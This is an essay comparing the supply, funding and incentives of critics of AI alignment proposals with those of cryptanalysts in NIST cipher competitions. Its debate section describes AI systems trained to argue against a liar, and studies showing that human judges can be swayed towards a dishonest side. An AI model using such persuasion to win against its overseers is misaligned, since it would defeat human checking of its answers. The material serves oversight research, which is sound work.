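# Who Checks Alignment Proposals: Incentives and Numbers of Critics Compared with Cryptanalysis

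## What cryptanalysts do and what critics of alignment proposals do

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. Intelligence agencies practise it in secret, but other people attack schemes they did not design and publish what they find.

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Its researchers publish designs, as cryptographers do, and can miss mistakes in them. The usual contrast is that cryptography has conferences and public contests that expose such mistakes, while alignment has few people whose job is to look for them, and much of the criticism appears in forum posts. Testing this contrast requires knowing what each kind of critic does and how anyone can tell whether a criticism is right.

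### Ciphers, security claims and breaks

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, so that only someone who has the key can unscramble it. The method is usually public, so an attacker can always try every possible key until one works. This is called brute force. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the designer of a cipher with such a key will normally state that no attack takes less computation than trying them all. A designer's statement of how much computation an attack needs is called a security claim.

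Suppose a designer claims that any attack needs at least 2^128 operations, and somebody then publishes one that needs 2^64. The new attack divides the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would finish it in about seven months, whereas brute force would take about 10^19 years. This is a break, meaning a published attack that needs fewer operations than the designer claimed.

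Anyone who doubts the attack can run it with the necessary machine, or run it on a reduced version of the cipher and count the operations. Most ciphers repeat the same scrambling step many times, in rounds, and a reduced version has fewer rounds, which makes it weaker. The Data Encryption Standard, an American standard from the 1970s, has 16 rounds, and an analyst might start with eight. According to Bruce Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, most breaks begin on reduced versions and reach the full cipher later, sometimes years later.

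The threshold for a break has little to do with practical danger. If brute force needs 2^128 encryptions, Schneier counts an attack that needs 2^110 as a break, although nobody could carry out either. Some breaks do matter immediately. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, relayed news of an attack on a protocol for smart electricity grids that took about 2^25 (34 million) simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in a moment.

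The numbers are sometimes less certain. NIST, the American standards agency, ran a contest for schemes meant to resist quantum computers. It set the minimum security level at the difficulty of finding a key of AES-128, a standard cipher, which it estimated would take 2^143 gates (elementary logical operations). *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) cites an estimate by the designers of one entry, Kyber-512, that the known attacks on it would take 2^151 gates. They added that this figure could be off by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction, so it could be well above or well below the minimum. Experts can therefore disagree for years about whether a scheme meets its target, but they agree on what the target is.

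People learn cryptanalysis mostly by practicing it. Schneier tells students to read the description of a cipher that somebody has already broken and spend at least a week attacking it without looking at the solution. If that fails, they should skim the published attack and try for another three days. Students can check their work against the published attacks, though he warns that some contain mistakes and that better attacks probably exist. He thinks students who cannot break even the easy ciphers should choose a different career.

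### Debate, an example of an alignment proposal

An alignment proposal describes a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking that it does. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version of AI safety via debate, a good example because its central claim can be stated in one sentence.

Developers often train AI systems by having people judge the answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written when all three were at OpenAI, proposes helping the judge by having two AI systems debate. Both systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and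 both systems train by playing it repeatedly. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answers directly.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge does not have to think of the passport problem unaided and, because each debate follows a single line of dispute, does not have to hear every argument about Alaska and Bali.

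Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^64, which is too many for a judge to count. Alice states a total and a figure for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the two halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, he picks again, and after 64 halvings they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players and a judge of limited computing power, debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Without debate, a judge who checks a proposed answer can settle only questions whose answers are easy to check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because the judge in the proof is a fixed algorithm, not a person.

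They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

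Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so a critic can look for a situation in which a lie wins even though the opponent replies as well as it can. One way is to construct such a case on paper, as researchers later did with what they call obfuscated arguments. Another is to test human judges and find that they side with the liar. Irving and colleagues raised this possibility, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Even if the claim holds, a critic could show that training does not in practice lead the two systems to play honestly. The proposal could fail in any of these ways even if its theorem is correct.

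Critics of an alignment proposal usually have no agreed numerical threshold for showing that it has failed. Irving and his co-authors described how debate should work, but did not say how often a human judge must be right, or against how skilled a liar, for it to count as working.

Two papers from October 2026 tested debate with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single AI advocate did not improve accuracy. With weaker AI models as judges, results were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical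 significance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found with 369 participants that the way a side presented its case could move verdicts towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

Carro and her co-authors read their human results as support for debate, and Liu and colleagues read theirs as exposing a vulnerability. Both sets of results can be true. Guessing between two statements would score 50%, so 57.6% is a real improvement on where the judges started but still a poor score for anything a safety case would rely on. A cryptanalyst would compare the result with the designer's claim. Here readers have to supply the standard themselves, and a defender can always answer that a different form of debate, with better judges or different rules, would have done better. Sometimes the defender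 is right. In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges voting might do better than one, and when Carro and colleagues tried a weighted vote, human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also report that earlier debate experiments had used a single judge, so about eight years passed before this test of a remedy the designers had suggested in their first paper.

It is also hard to see what could serve as Schneier's answer key for alignment proposals. A student who finds an attack on a cipher knows within a week whether it works, but someone who suspects a flaw in debate may need several hundred participants to test it, and people may then disagree about what the result means.

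Not everyone who does such work is a dedicated critic, meaning someone whose paid or main work is finding flaws in other people's proposals. A university group that tests debate once and then returns to other research doesn't meet this definition, and neither do many cryptographers, since they design schemes as well as attack them. Any count of critics has to use the same definition for both fields.

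### Why designers cannot check their own work

Alignment researchers do look for faults in their own ideas, and the 2018 debate paper has a section on reasons to worry. Cryptographers have long argued that other people need to look for faults too. In a 1998 essay for amateur designers, Schneier wrote that anyone, however expert or clueless, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break." He explains in *Schneier's Law* that the hard part is making one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and that the only way to show this is to have the best cryptographers spend years analyzing it. The novelist Cory Doctorow named the remark Schneier's Law. Charles Babbage had made much the same complaint in 1864, that everyone with a slight acquaintance with deciphering was convinced he could write a cipher that no one else could read.

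A designer who searches for attacks will think of the ones he already guarded against, so his failure to find more may reflect the limits of his search as much as the strength of the cipher. Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client with no training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day, and broke the client's repaired version in two days. Most weak designs get less attention than this. Some survive a short first review and are never examined again, which Schneier considers no reason to trust them. Likewise, an alignment proposal that has drawn no objections may be sound, or nobody may have tried to find its flaws.

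Cryptanalysts can also take years to publicly break an insecure function. MD5, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, was published in 1992 with the conjecture that finding two files with the same fingerprint would take 2^64 operations. Bernstein (2024) notes in *Cryptographic competitions* that cryptanalysts gave early warnings, but a public break took 12 years. He thinks MD5 was insecure throughout that time and that a well-funded attacker could have broken it much earlier.

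Schneier advises asking the designers of any security system who they are and what they have broken. The same questions could be put to people who propose ways to align AI. A cryptographer can answer with a list of broken ciphers and the number of operations each attack requires, but an alignment researcher whose best work was a persuasive objection to the debate proposal has nothing as easy to show a stranger or a hiring committee.

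### What could explain a shortage of critics

Funding, credit and access might explain why some proposals get more scrutiny than others. Funding determines whether anyone can afford to spend working days looking for other people's mistakes. Critics who find a mistake can earn publications, jobs and reputation. The people who broke SIKE and Rainbow, two schemes that had gone far in NIST's contest, had a result that any cryptographer could recognise. Access determines what critics can examine. NIST publicly posted the full specifications of the schemes in its contest, while a company that trains an AI model may only let outsiders send the model questions.

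No single kind of evidence can separate these influences. Counts of people and money show how many people could be looking for flaws, but not how well they look. Records of cipher competitions show how many schemes were broken and how quickly, but they cover only published attacks. Bernstein treats every unclear case as safe and warns that the true failure rates could be much higher. Publications and careers show what a field rewards, though they omit criticism that nobody could publish. Case histories show how particular flaws were found, so they leave out the flaws that nobody found. Access terms show what a critic may examine, but not whether that access would have helped. Controlled experiments can vary one influence while holding the others fixed, usually on tasks much smaller than real ones. Theoretical argument can work out what more critics would achieve under stated assumptions,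 but somebody still has to check the assumptions.

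## Counts of people and money in the two fields

Most counts of people in AI safety and cryptography include everyone in the field, whether they design things or look for flaws, so they give at best an upper limit on the number of critics. For AI safety, a yearly survey also lists the known criticisms of each line of research.

### How many people work on AI safety

Estimates of a field's size count full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half the week on safety count as one. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

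He listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and the names on its publications. He calls each estimate an intuitive guess. For organisations that also do other work, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety, and he thinks some of those guesses may be too high.

The total is more likely to be too low than too high. McAleese started from organisations, so he could easily miss a professor who works on alignment with two students in an ordinary computer science department. At the big AI companies he counted only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He acknowledges that many other employees sometimes work on safety and that including them could raise the figure significantly. One reader told him that Google DeepMind's safety team had more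 than 40 people, whereas his list had 30.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, and by 2025 his estimate for that year was more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, today's figure may be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese attributed part of the rise to his new model, which assigns each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. This would inflate the past figures but not the present total.

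He also fitted a growth rate of 21% a year. If that continued, the 600 FTEs of September 2025 would have grown to about 730 by autumn 2026.

McAleese sorted the organisations by subject, so his data do not show how many of the 600 are critics. His three largest categories are interpretability, language model safety, and a miscellaneous group that includes research on supervising AI systems.

### The criticisms on record

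Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is more useful for finding critics. It divides the field into research agendas and, for most of them, lists the people involved, the funders, a rough number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) and the existing critiques. An agenda is a group of papers with similar methods or aims, or sometimes just the same leaders. Debate is one agenda, but others are much broader and contain several proposals.

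The reviewers went through a year of alignment preprints and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They call the review shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They used only public information, so the review leaves out criticism shared in private documents or inside companies.

Arb Research's staff estimates run from 3 FTEs for one mathematical agenda to between 100 and 200 for reverse-engineering what neural networks compute. The low ends of the estimates add up to about 1,100 FTEs, nearly twice McAleese's total. That sum excludes the people who adjust models' behaviour as part of ordinary development, whom Arb Research puts at more than 500 "in some sense". Arb Research's total is higher partly because the same researcher can appear under several agendas, and partly because it seems to include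 company staff whom McAleese left out.

The review covers 73 agendas, excluding a catch-all entry for miscellaneous tests. Of these, 44 have at least one critique of their own, and another six are variations on a single approach and share a list of general critiques. At most 23 have no critiques. All 11 agendas that develop tests of AI models have at least one.

By this measure, at least two-thirds of alignment research has drawn some criticism, which is more than the usual contrast with cryptography suggests. Some agendas have several critiques, and reverse-engineering neural networks has at least seven. But the same critics recur. Two essays against mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, are each listed under three agendas, and David Matolcsi is the only listed critic of two theoretical agendas.

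Many of the critics also work on the agendas they criticise. For at least seven of the 44 agendas, a listed critique is also one of the agenda's own outputs. One of these is a self-critique that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team included in its research plan. Lewis Smith and Bilal Chughtai co-wrote a listed critique of detectors of lying and deception in AI systems, and Arb Research also names them among the people working on those detectors. Such critics know the subject well and can be severe. Smith was also first author of a paper in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for a method it had been using and gave that method lower priority. But these researchers are mostly checking their own area, so the warning in Schneier's Law applies to them too.

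The review lists little criticism of some proposals. The only critique listed under debate is from 2022, four years after the original paper. Under Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's plan to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own, the reviewers wrote that critiques were "hard to find" and pointed readers to a comment by one researcher and a discussion between two others. For assistance games, in which an AI system has to learn what a person wants while helping them, the entry listed as a critique summarizes how people have stated the problem over the years.

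At least one critique listed in the LessWrong version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* did not exist. A commenter speaking for AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that the critique of its work had an invented title and a placeholder for a link, and suspected that a language model had made it up. The titles of three of the company's own publications were also wrong. The entry now lists the real publications and has a blank space after "Critiques". The reviewers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. They had covered 73 agendas at two hours each, so such mistakes are not very surprising, but the count of 44 is therefore approximate.

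The review also lists Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger. Its members may be the closest thing in the field to dedicated critics, although they would need to criticise their own employer's methods. Arb Research also estimates that more than 100 FTEs do red-teaming, which means attacking AI models to see what goes wrong. Their work can expose a flaw in a training method, but many of them are testing a particular model rather than a proposal.

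### How many cryptographers there are

The nearest thing to a head count of cryptographers is the membership of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the field's main scientific society. It had 1,702 members in 2013, according to the reference article *International Association for Cryptologic Research*. Anyone who supports the association's purpose can join, according to IACR's *Membership* page, so a member might be a student, a retired professor or an engineer who never publishes. The field has also grown since 2013.

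IACR runs three general conferences a year, Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt. In slides for the members' meeting at Crypto 2025, the association's president, Michel Abdalla (2025), put their combined submissions at more than 1,500 a year and the acceptance rate at 20% or more, which would make about 300 accepted papers a year. Crypto 2025 received and accepted more papers than any previous Crypto. The association was considering how to organise a single conference with 1,200 submissions, which it thought could happen within five to ten years.

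There are fewer than 1,500 different papers, because authors often send a paper rejected by one conference to the next. Abdalla asked members whether to merge the three reviewing processes, partly so that reviewers would not have to start again each time a paper was resubmitted. Reviewing is a form of criticism, since a reviewer may notice that a new scheme is insecure before anyone else has read about it. The association depends on volunteers to organise this reviewing.

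The alignment literature was much smaller in 2022. In a reply to readers of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese cited a study that found fewer than 20 new Alignment Forum posts and preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts grew much faster than preprints. The 2022 total is not directly comparable to IACR's 1,500 submissions, since a forum post can be a page of speculation.

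Most cryptography papers are not attacks either. Each year, at each of its general conferences, IACR gives an award to a paper from 15 years earlier that has had a lasting impact. Only one of the three winners in 2025 was cryptanalysis. It reported the factoring of a 768-bit number of the kind used in RSA, an encryption scheme that becomes insecure if someone can split such a number into its two prime factors. Of the other two, one introduced a mathematical problem on which cryptographers now build encryption schemes, and the other described a way to derive secret keys. Three papers are far too few to estimate the share of cryptanalysis, but they show why IACR's membership cannot be used as a count of the people who work on attacks.

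### Critics per proposal

IACR members, conference papers and FTEs are different units, so any ratio between the fields depends on assumptions. The table gives low and high estimates of the number of critics per live proposal in each field. A live proposal is one that people still take seriously.

| Case | People | Share who are critics | Critics | Live proposals | Critics per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
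| Alignment, low | 600 | 1 in 50 | 12 | 73 | 0.16 |
| Alignment, high | 1,200 | 1 in 6 | 200 | 73 | 2.7 |
| Cryptography, low | 1,702 | 1 in 20 | 85 | 300 | 0.28 |
| Cryptography, high | 1,702 | 1 in 5 | 340 | 73 | 4.7 |

For alignment, the low case starts from McAleese's estimate of 600 FTEs. The high case doubles it, because one of his readers suggested the true number could be up to twice as large. Both cases treat each of Arb Research's agendas as one proposal. The high share of critics, one in six, is roughly 100 red-teamers out of 600 people, which generously counts every red-teamer as a critic of proposals. The low share, one in 50, is a guess.

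For cryptography, both cases count all of IACR's 2013 members as working full time. The assumed number of live schemes is 300 in the low case, as though every paper accepted in a year at the three general conferences contained a new scheme that needed attacking, and only 73 in the high case, to match alignment. The shares of one in 20 and one in five are also guesses.

Cryptography has about 1.7 times as many people as alignment, whether the low estimates or the high estimates are compared. But the ranges overlap almost completely, and the high estimate for alignment is nearly ten times the low estimate for cryptography. These head counts cannot show that cryptography has more critics per proposal. Showing that would require knowing what share of each field's working time goes into attacking other people's work.

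Two adjustments would probably make alignment look worse. First, an agenda often contains several proposals. If the average were five, the alignment figures would fall to about 0.03 and 0.5, although the high case would still exceed the low case for cryptography. Second, cryptanalysts can move more easily between targets. Someone who has learned to attack one block cipher can use many of the same techniques on the next, while an expert on neural network internals has no particular advantage in running a debate experiment with several hundred human judges.

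An average also doesn't show how unevenly people spread their attention. In alignment, the mathematical agenda with only 3 FTEs has a named critic, but the reviewers found almost no published criticism of Scientist AI, which has famous backers.

### Who pays for criticism

The largest recent call for alignment research with published results is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI is a government body that tests AI models and funds research on their safety. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

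UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or less than 7.5% of applications. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average would be £450,000 each, but UK AISI planned another round, so the true average is probably lower.

UK AISI's announcement describes three of the projects, none of which is meant to test somebody else's proposal. Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing Scientist AI. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the training of AI models more predictable, and they will test a method that Silverstein helped to invent.

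Some of the other 57 projects may well test existing proposals, as UK AISI says the money should help people "stress-test ideas at scale". However, its selection criteria may not favour critics. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. An application to replicate another group's experiment could do well on four of these but would struggle on innovation. Expert reviewers examined the shortlisted applications in depth, but they were assessing research plans, and a good plan can still lead to a method that fails.

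Private foundations have given more in total. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also published a call in 2025 offering $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety. The totals don't show how much of either sum has paid people to test other people's proposals.

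Scientist AI shows that a proposal can get funding before it gets criticism. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten FTEs work on it and names six funders: Coefficient Giving, the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the British research agency ARIA. It now also has a grant from the Alignment Project. This does not mean that the plan is bad, and private reviews may have persuaded the funders. But outsiders cannot read such reviews or check whether the reviewers looked for the right flaws.

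A critic also has few possible employers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds at least 25 of the 73 agendas in Arb Research's review, and it also funded the review. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fund many of the others. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large Western developers it profiles. Someone who wanted to spend several years looking for flaws in alignment proposals would therefore often have to seek funding from an organisation that had funded those proposals.

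A foundation has good reason to find out which of its grants are not working, and Coefficient Giving paid for a review that lists criticisms of work it supports. But a critic who depends on one foundation for next year's salary has reason to be careful about criticizing work that foundation funds.

Cryptanalysts usually draw a salary from an employer with no stake in the scheme they attack. The RSA paper honoured in 2025 had 13 authors, who worked at universities in Lausanne and Bonn, public research institutes in France and the Netherlands, the Japanese telephone company NTT and Microsoft. None of these employers had designed RSA. Intelligence agencies also hire cryptanalysts but keep their numbers and most of their results secret. Some companies sell cryptanalysis as a service, and then the designer pays for the attack. Bruce Schneier's company, for example, broke a client's home-made cipher.

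A cryptographer with a permanent university job can spend a year on a cipher without first persuading anybody that it is worth attacking, and can drop it if nothing comes of it. A failed attack may be harder to publish, but the cryptographer's salary does not depend on it. Some alignment researchers are in this position. Arb Research names academics or academic grants among the funders of more than a dozen agendas, many of them in interpretability, where a university group can work on small or openly available models without asking a company for access.

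## What cipher competitions show about the supply of attackers

Cipher competitions give more direct evidence than head counts, which do not measure how much time cryptographers spend attacking other people's schemes. Each competition starts with a public list of targets on a known date, and most of the people who break those targets publish under their own names.

### How a competition works

The organiser, often NIST, announces what a scheme must do, how hard it must be to attack and when entries are due. Design teams send in a specification, working code and a summary of the attacks they know about. NIST posts every complete entry on its website, and anyone who finds a flaw can write to a public mailing list or publish a paper. After a year or so, NIST drops the entries that look too weak or too slow. The remaining teams may repair their designs, and cryptanalysts continue to attack the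 schemes still on the list. After several rounds, one or a few schemes become standards.

Bernstein's survey of competitions gives the sizes of seven. The AES contest began in 1998 with 15 entries, had five left after 14 months and had a winner after 28 months. The contest for SHA-3, a function that makes fingerprints of files as MD5 does, began in 2008 with 51 entries and took four years. NIST's post-quantum contest began in 2017 with 69 entries, of which 26 remained after 13 months and 15 after 31 months. After 55 months, NIST chose four to standardise and kept four more under study.

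The prize in a cipher competition is large. Bernstein cites an estimate that AES produced $250 billion in economic benefits worldwide between 1996 and 2017. Only a few entries can win, so a team that breaks a rival's scheme improves its own chances. The team is also well prepared, because it has just spent months or years on a similar design. Bernstein and his frequent co-author Tanja Lange helped to break four post-quantum entries while they had entries of their own.

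Rivalry can also produce bad criticism. Bernstein warns that if organisers marked an entry down whenever somebody claimed to see a dangerous structure in it, competing teams would make superficial claims. When he organised CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that also detect tampering, he expected teams to answer published analyses promptly and in public. He also warned that anyone who lobbied the selection committee in private should expect to be disqualified.

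Alignment researchers have less reason to attack each other's proposals than entrants in a cipher competition do. A developer can use several alignment methods at once, so the designers of debate gain little by showing that Scientist AI does not work. Applicants to the Alignment Project competed for the same money, but expert reviewers, not rival applicants, examined their plans.

### What happened to the 69 post-quantum entries

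Cryptanalysts publicly broke five of the 15 AES entries within 12 months. That is a small sample, but Bernstein's 2023 study tracks all 69 post-quantum entries up to 1 November 2023.

He calls an entry broken if published work shows that attacking it is easier than finding an AES-128 key, the minimum NIST had set. He considers only the original 2017 design and the smallest version the designers seriously proposed. He does not count attacks that exploit programming mistakes or work only on later revisions. If the literature leaves it unclear how hard an attack is, he treats the entry as safe.

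By this rule, attackers broke 21 entries in the first round. (Bernstein's study gives 20 in one early sentence, but 21 in its list, tables and totals.) Attackers later broke 12 of the other 48, including 10 of the 28 that NIST had selected for its second round.

| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
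| Unbroken after round 1, selected by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken after round 1, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A recount of the schemes in Bernstein's tables gives the same totals. His figure is 28, while NIST's list has 26, because some teams had merged. Three of the 26 combined seven original entries, and Bernstein leaves out two others that he considers new designs.

Most of the breaks were clear-cut. For 20 of the 33, somebody had run the attack or published one that takes almost no time. Beullens and Blackburn could forge signatures for the entry WalnutDSA in under a second. Beullens's attack on Rainbow took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Only EMBLEM is borderline. Bernstein's highest estimate for attacking it is 2^136 operations, against 2^143 for AES-128, so a better calculation could conceivably move it back among the unbroken entries.

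Bernstein is not a neutral observer, since he has entries in NIST's contest, has gone to court for the agency's internal records, and is scathing about how it works. But he publishes his data. He also checked his list of early breaks against one compiled by other people and investigated every difference. He reports that NIST claimed to have an attack on an entry called pqNTRUSign and later admitted that it had no concrete one.

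In the first round, attackers broke 30% of the post-quantum entries in 13 months, compared with 33% of the AES entries in 12, although there were more than four times as many post-quantum entries. If a small, constant supply of attackers had limited the number of successful attacks, the share broken should have fallen. Either more people were attacking by 2017, or more of the entries were easy to break.

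### Why the schemes that NIST selected did worse

Attackers later broke 36% of the schemes NIST selected and only 10% of the unbroken schemes it dropped, even though a year of public attacks followed by expert selection should leave a safer group. Bernstein calculated that if NIST had picked 28 of the 48 schemes at random, and every scheme had the same chance of failing, the probability of at least 10 failures among the 28 and at most 12 overall would be below 1%. A simpler test, which takes the 12 breaks as given, gives a probability of about 4% that at least 10 of them would be among 28 schemes picked at random.

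Both calculations treat the breaks as independent, but Bernstein warns that they were not. One paper broke four selected schemes that rested on similar mathematics, and another broke two closely related ones, LEDAkem and LEDApkc. If each family counts as one scheme, attackers broke six of 24 selected schemes and two of the 20 that NIST dropped. If NIST had chosen at random, at least six of those eight breaks would fall among the selected schemes about 19% of the time, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation.

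Bernstein also suggests that NIST may have cared more about speed than security, and that faster schemes may be weaker. In the AES contest, NIST judged that the winning cipher, Rijndael, had an adequate security margin and that its rival Serpent had a high one. NIST's only complaints about Serpent were about performance.

Alternatively, selection may attract attackers. A scheme that might become a standard is a better target than one that has been dropped, so the dropped schemes may be just as weak but less thoroughly examined. Bernstein imagines attackers breaking six more of the 20 dropped schemes and none of the selected ones. The failure rate for all 48 would then be 37.5%, slightly above the rate for NIST's selections, so the selection would look mildly helpful.

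There is some evidence that attackers concentrate on the schemes a competition selects. One paper described an attack on a family of signature schemes that included three entries. It calculated how much computation the attack would take against GeMSS, which NIST had kept, but not against the two NIST had dropped. However, the attack applies to all three, and several other dropped schemes closely resemble selected ones, so dropped schemes still get some indirect scrutiny. Bernstein proposes studying how cryptanalysts chose to spend their time, which would test whether attackers follow selection more directly than waiting for further breaks.

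The rules of a contest can also steer attackers away from a problem. The post-quantum contest was meant to find schemes that resist quantum computers, yet none of the 33 breaks used a quantum attack. Finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^128 operations on an ordinary computer or 2^64 on a quantum one, and beating either figure counts as a break. For almost every entry, the best known attacks came closer to beating the ordinary figure, so cryptanalysts had more to gain from improving ordinary attacks. One group found a faster ordinary algorithm for attacking lattice schemes and estimated that a quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks at sizes that matter, but stressed that no entry's claimed security level was affected. Years passed before anyone published a detailed analysis of the computing resources the quantum version would need. Quantum attacks may be hard to find, or of little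 use against these schemes, but Bernstein thinks NIST's rules could have discouraged people from looking.

### The attackers

Bernstein names about 55 people in his list of breaks. This is fewer than the 85 critics in the low estimate for cryptography as a whole, although his list omits everyone who attacked an entry and failed. Seven people recur often:

| Attacker | Entries they helped to break |
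|---|---|
| Jean-Pierre Tillich | 7 |
| Ray Perlner | 7 |
| Philippe Gaborit | 6 |
| Ward Beullens | 4 |
| Lorenz Panny | 4 |
| Daniel Bernstein | 4 |
| Tanja Lange | 4 |

For 22 of the 33 entries, at least one of the seven helped find the break. The paper that broke four schemes at once inflates the counts for Tillich, Perlner and Gaborit, who all co-wrote it. Without those four schemes, the seven still helped break 18 of the remaining 29. Arb Research's list of critiques also repeats the same names under several alignment agendas, so both fields depend heavily on a few critics.

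Rivals were not the only attackers. Perlner works for NIST, which ran the contest, and he or his colleagues took part in breaking seven entries. Gaborit helped design all four of the schemes that were broken together, and then helped break them. The nearest equivalents in alignment are researchers who criticise their own agenda, and they may be a better source of serious criticism than one would expect.

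Bernstein describes separate groups independently finding attacks on the same entry in two cases, CFPKM and SIKE. For most entries, there is no sign that a second group was about to find the same flaw. But people generally stop looking once somebody has published a break, so a second group was probably close more often than the list suggests.

### Forty new signature schemes

NIST opened another contest in 2022, this time only for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it. The signature schemes it had already chosen relied mostly on one kind of mathematics, and NIST wanted alternatives in case somebody found a general attack on it. NIST received 50 entries by June 2023 and accepted 40.

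NIST posted the submissions on the morning of 17 July. Moody (2023) explained in *Onramp submissions are posted!* that the agency had checked only whether the entries were complete, and had accepted some despite knowing of attacks that affected their security claims. By the next afternoon, Apon (2023) had circulated *Battle Report (first 30 hours, Add'l Sigs Round 1)*, a tally of claimed attacks.

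Beullens replied that crossing one of the entries, ALTEQ, off the list might be too harsh. He thought the designers' code had left out a check that their specification implied, and that including it would add little overhead. He thought another entry, MEDS, had the same bug but used settings that made the attack impractical. He was impressed that the attacker had found the problem so quickly, and said he could imagine it going unnoticed for much longer. Within two days, one cryptographer had found a flaw and another had publicly explained how serious it was.

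In October 2024, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros et al., 2024) announced that 14 schemes would continue. The report explains why those 14 were kept but gives no detailed reasons for dropping the others, so it does not show how many had fallen to attacks. Some schemes advanced despite serious attacks. SNOVA's designers changed its parameters after one attack and it then suffered another, but NIST kept the scheme because some versions were unbroken and had very small keys.

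Alagic and colleagues called for more security research on 11 of the 14 schemes. For example, they encouraged deeper study of the assumptions behind HAWK and said cryptographers still had to become familiar with the techniques in FAEST. By then, the schemes had been public for 15 months in a contest that cryptographers around the world were following.

By May 2026, nine candidates remained in NIST's signature competition, according to *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026). Four of them are UOV, a design from the 1990s, and its variants MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), by a security consultant, reports that an attack published in early 2025 pushed three of UOV's four proposed versions below their security targets and broke most versions of SNOVA, but did not affect QR-UOV. NIST kept all four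 schemes because nobody had broken the underlying construction and because their signatures could be unusually small, but it signalled that it would probably want another round before standardising any of them.

The designers of HAWK, one of the nine candidates, withdrew it on 29 July 2026 after the AI developer Anthropic disclosed an attack that recovers the secret key and halves the scheme's effective security margin, according to Encryption Consulting (2026), a company that sells advice on encryption. HAWK had by then been public for three years and had passed two rounds of review.

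### The overworked cryptanalyst

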